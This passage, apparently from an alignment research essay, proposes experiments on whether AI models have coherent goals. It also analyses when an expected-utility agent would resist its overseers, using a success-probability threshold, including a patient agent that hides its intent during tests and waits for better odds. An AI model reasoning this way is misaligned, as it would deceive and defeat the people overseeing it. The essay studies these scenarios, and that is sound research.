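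To settle whether planning depends on a shared way of valuing outcomes, researchers have to intervene inside the network. Suppose they found the activity that represents how good an outcome is when a model trades, and altered it so that the model treated a poor outcome as good. If the model also changed how it wrote software and negotiated in corresponding ways, it would have something like the utilities of the mentalistic reading of decision theory. Critics who describe networks as bundles of habits should find that very hard to explain. If only the trading changed, there would be no reason to expect goals learned in one job to govern another. Failure to find such activity would be weaker evidence, because it might be spread across many layers, as Arghal and colleagues' experiments suggest.

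The effect of training is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can start from copies of one network. They could train every copy with the same amount of computation but vary the variety and length of its training tasks, then test the copies on unrelated choices. Christiano's argument implies that variety will matter more than length, while Soares's implies that long tasks will have a large separate effect.

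Researchers could also vary the training method. One common method turns people's comparisons of answers into a single score for each answer, which rules out circular preferences. Some newer methods don't assume such a score exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that no study has yet checked whether models trained in these newer ways choose consistently. If they do, and become more consistent as they improve, that would be evidence that coherence comes from performing well. If they don't, developers may have built in the coherence of today's models.

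### What only stronger systems can show

Some questions will remain even if every experiment gives a clear answer. The most important is what a system will do when it could actually defeat the people trying to stop it. Suppose that successful resistance would bring an agent a gain of *G* over complying, and that failure would cost it *L*. An expected utility maximizer resists when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or

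$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If failure would be a quarter as bad for the agent as success would be good, the agent should resist whenever its chance of success is above 20%. Researchers can set up situations in which a model has reason to believe that its chance is much better than that and that failure would do it little harm. If capable models still comply, that suggests they have little to gain from resisting, which is evidence against the standard forecast.

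But a patient agent would count the loss of all its future opportunities as part of *L*. If it then stood to lose 99 times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it would wait until its chance of success was above 99%. It would comply in every experiment, just like an agent with no wish to resist, and it might also recognize that it was being tested. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out this hypothesis, but researchers who can read a model's internal activity might detect it making this calculation.

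Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will have to learn whatever they can about alignment before an AI could win, and that those lessons will then have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt the transition will be so sharp. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which can't take over the world, and they expect a long series of such systems to reveal problems while people can still fix them. If AI develops this way, each system that could resist in some limited setting but doesn't will provide evidence about the theory, though that evidence will be weakest about an agent that is waiting for a better chance. If capability jumps instead, there will be few such systems to learn from.

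Present systems also provide only limited evidence about self-improvement. Yudkowsky expects a capable agent to find and remove its own incoherence. Researchers can already let a model rewrite its own instructions or select training data for a small successor, then test whether the result chooses more consistently. But an agent that understood its own workings well enough to redesign them might act quite differently from these models. It might make itself coherent or, as Bales suggests, decide that its effort is better spent elsewhere.
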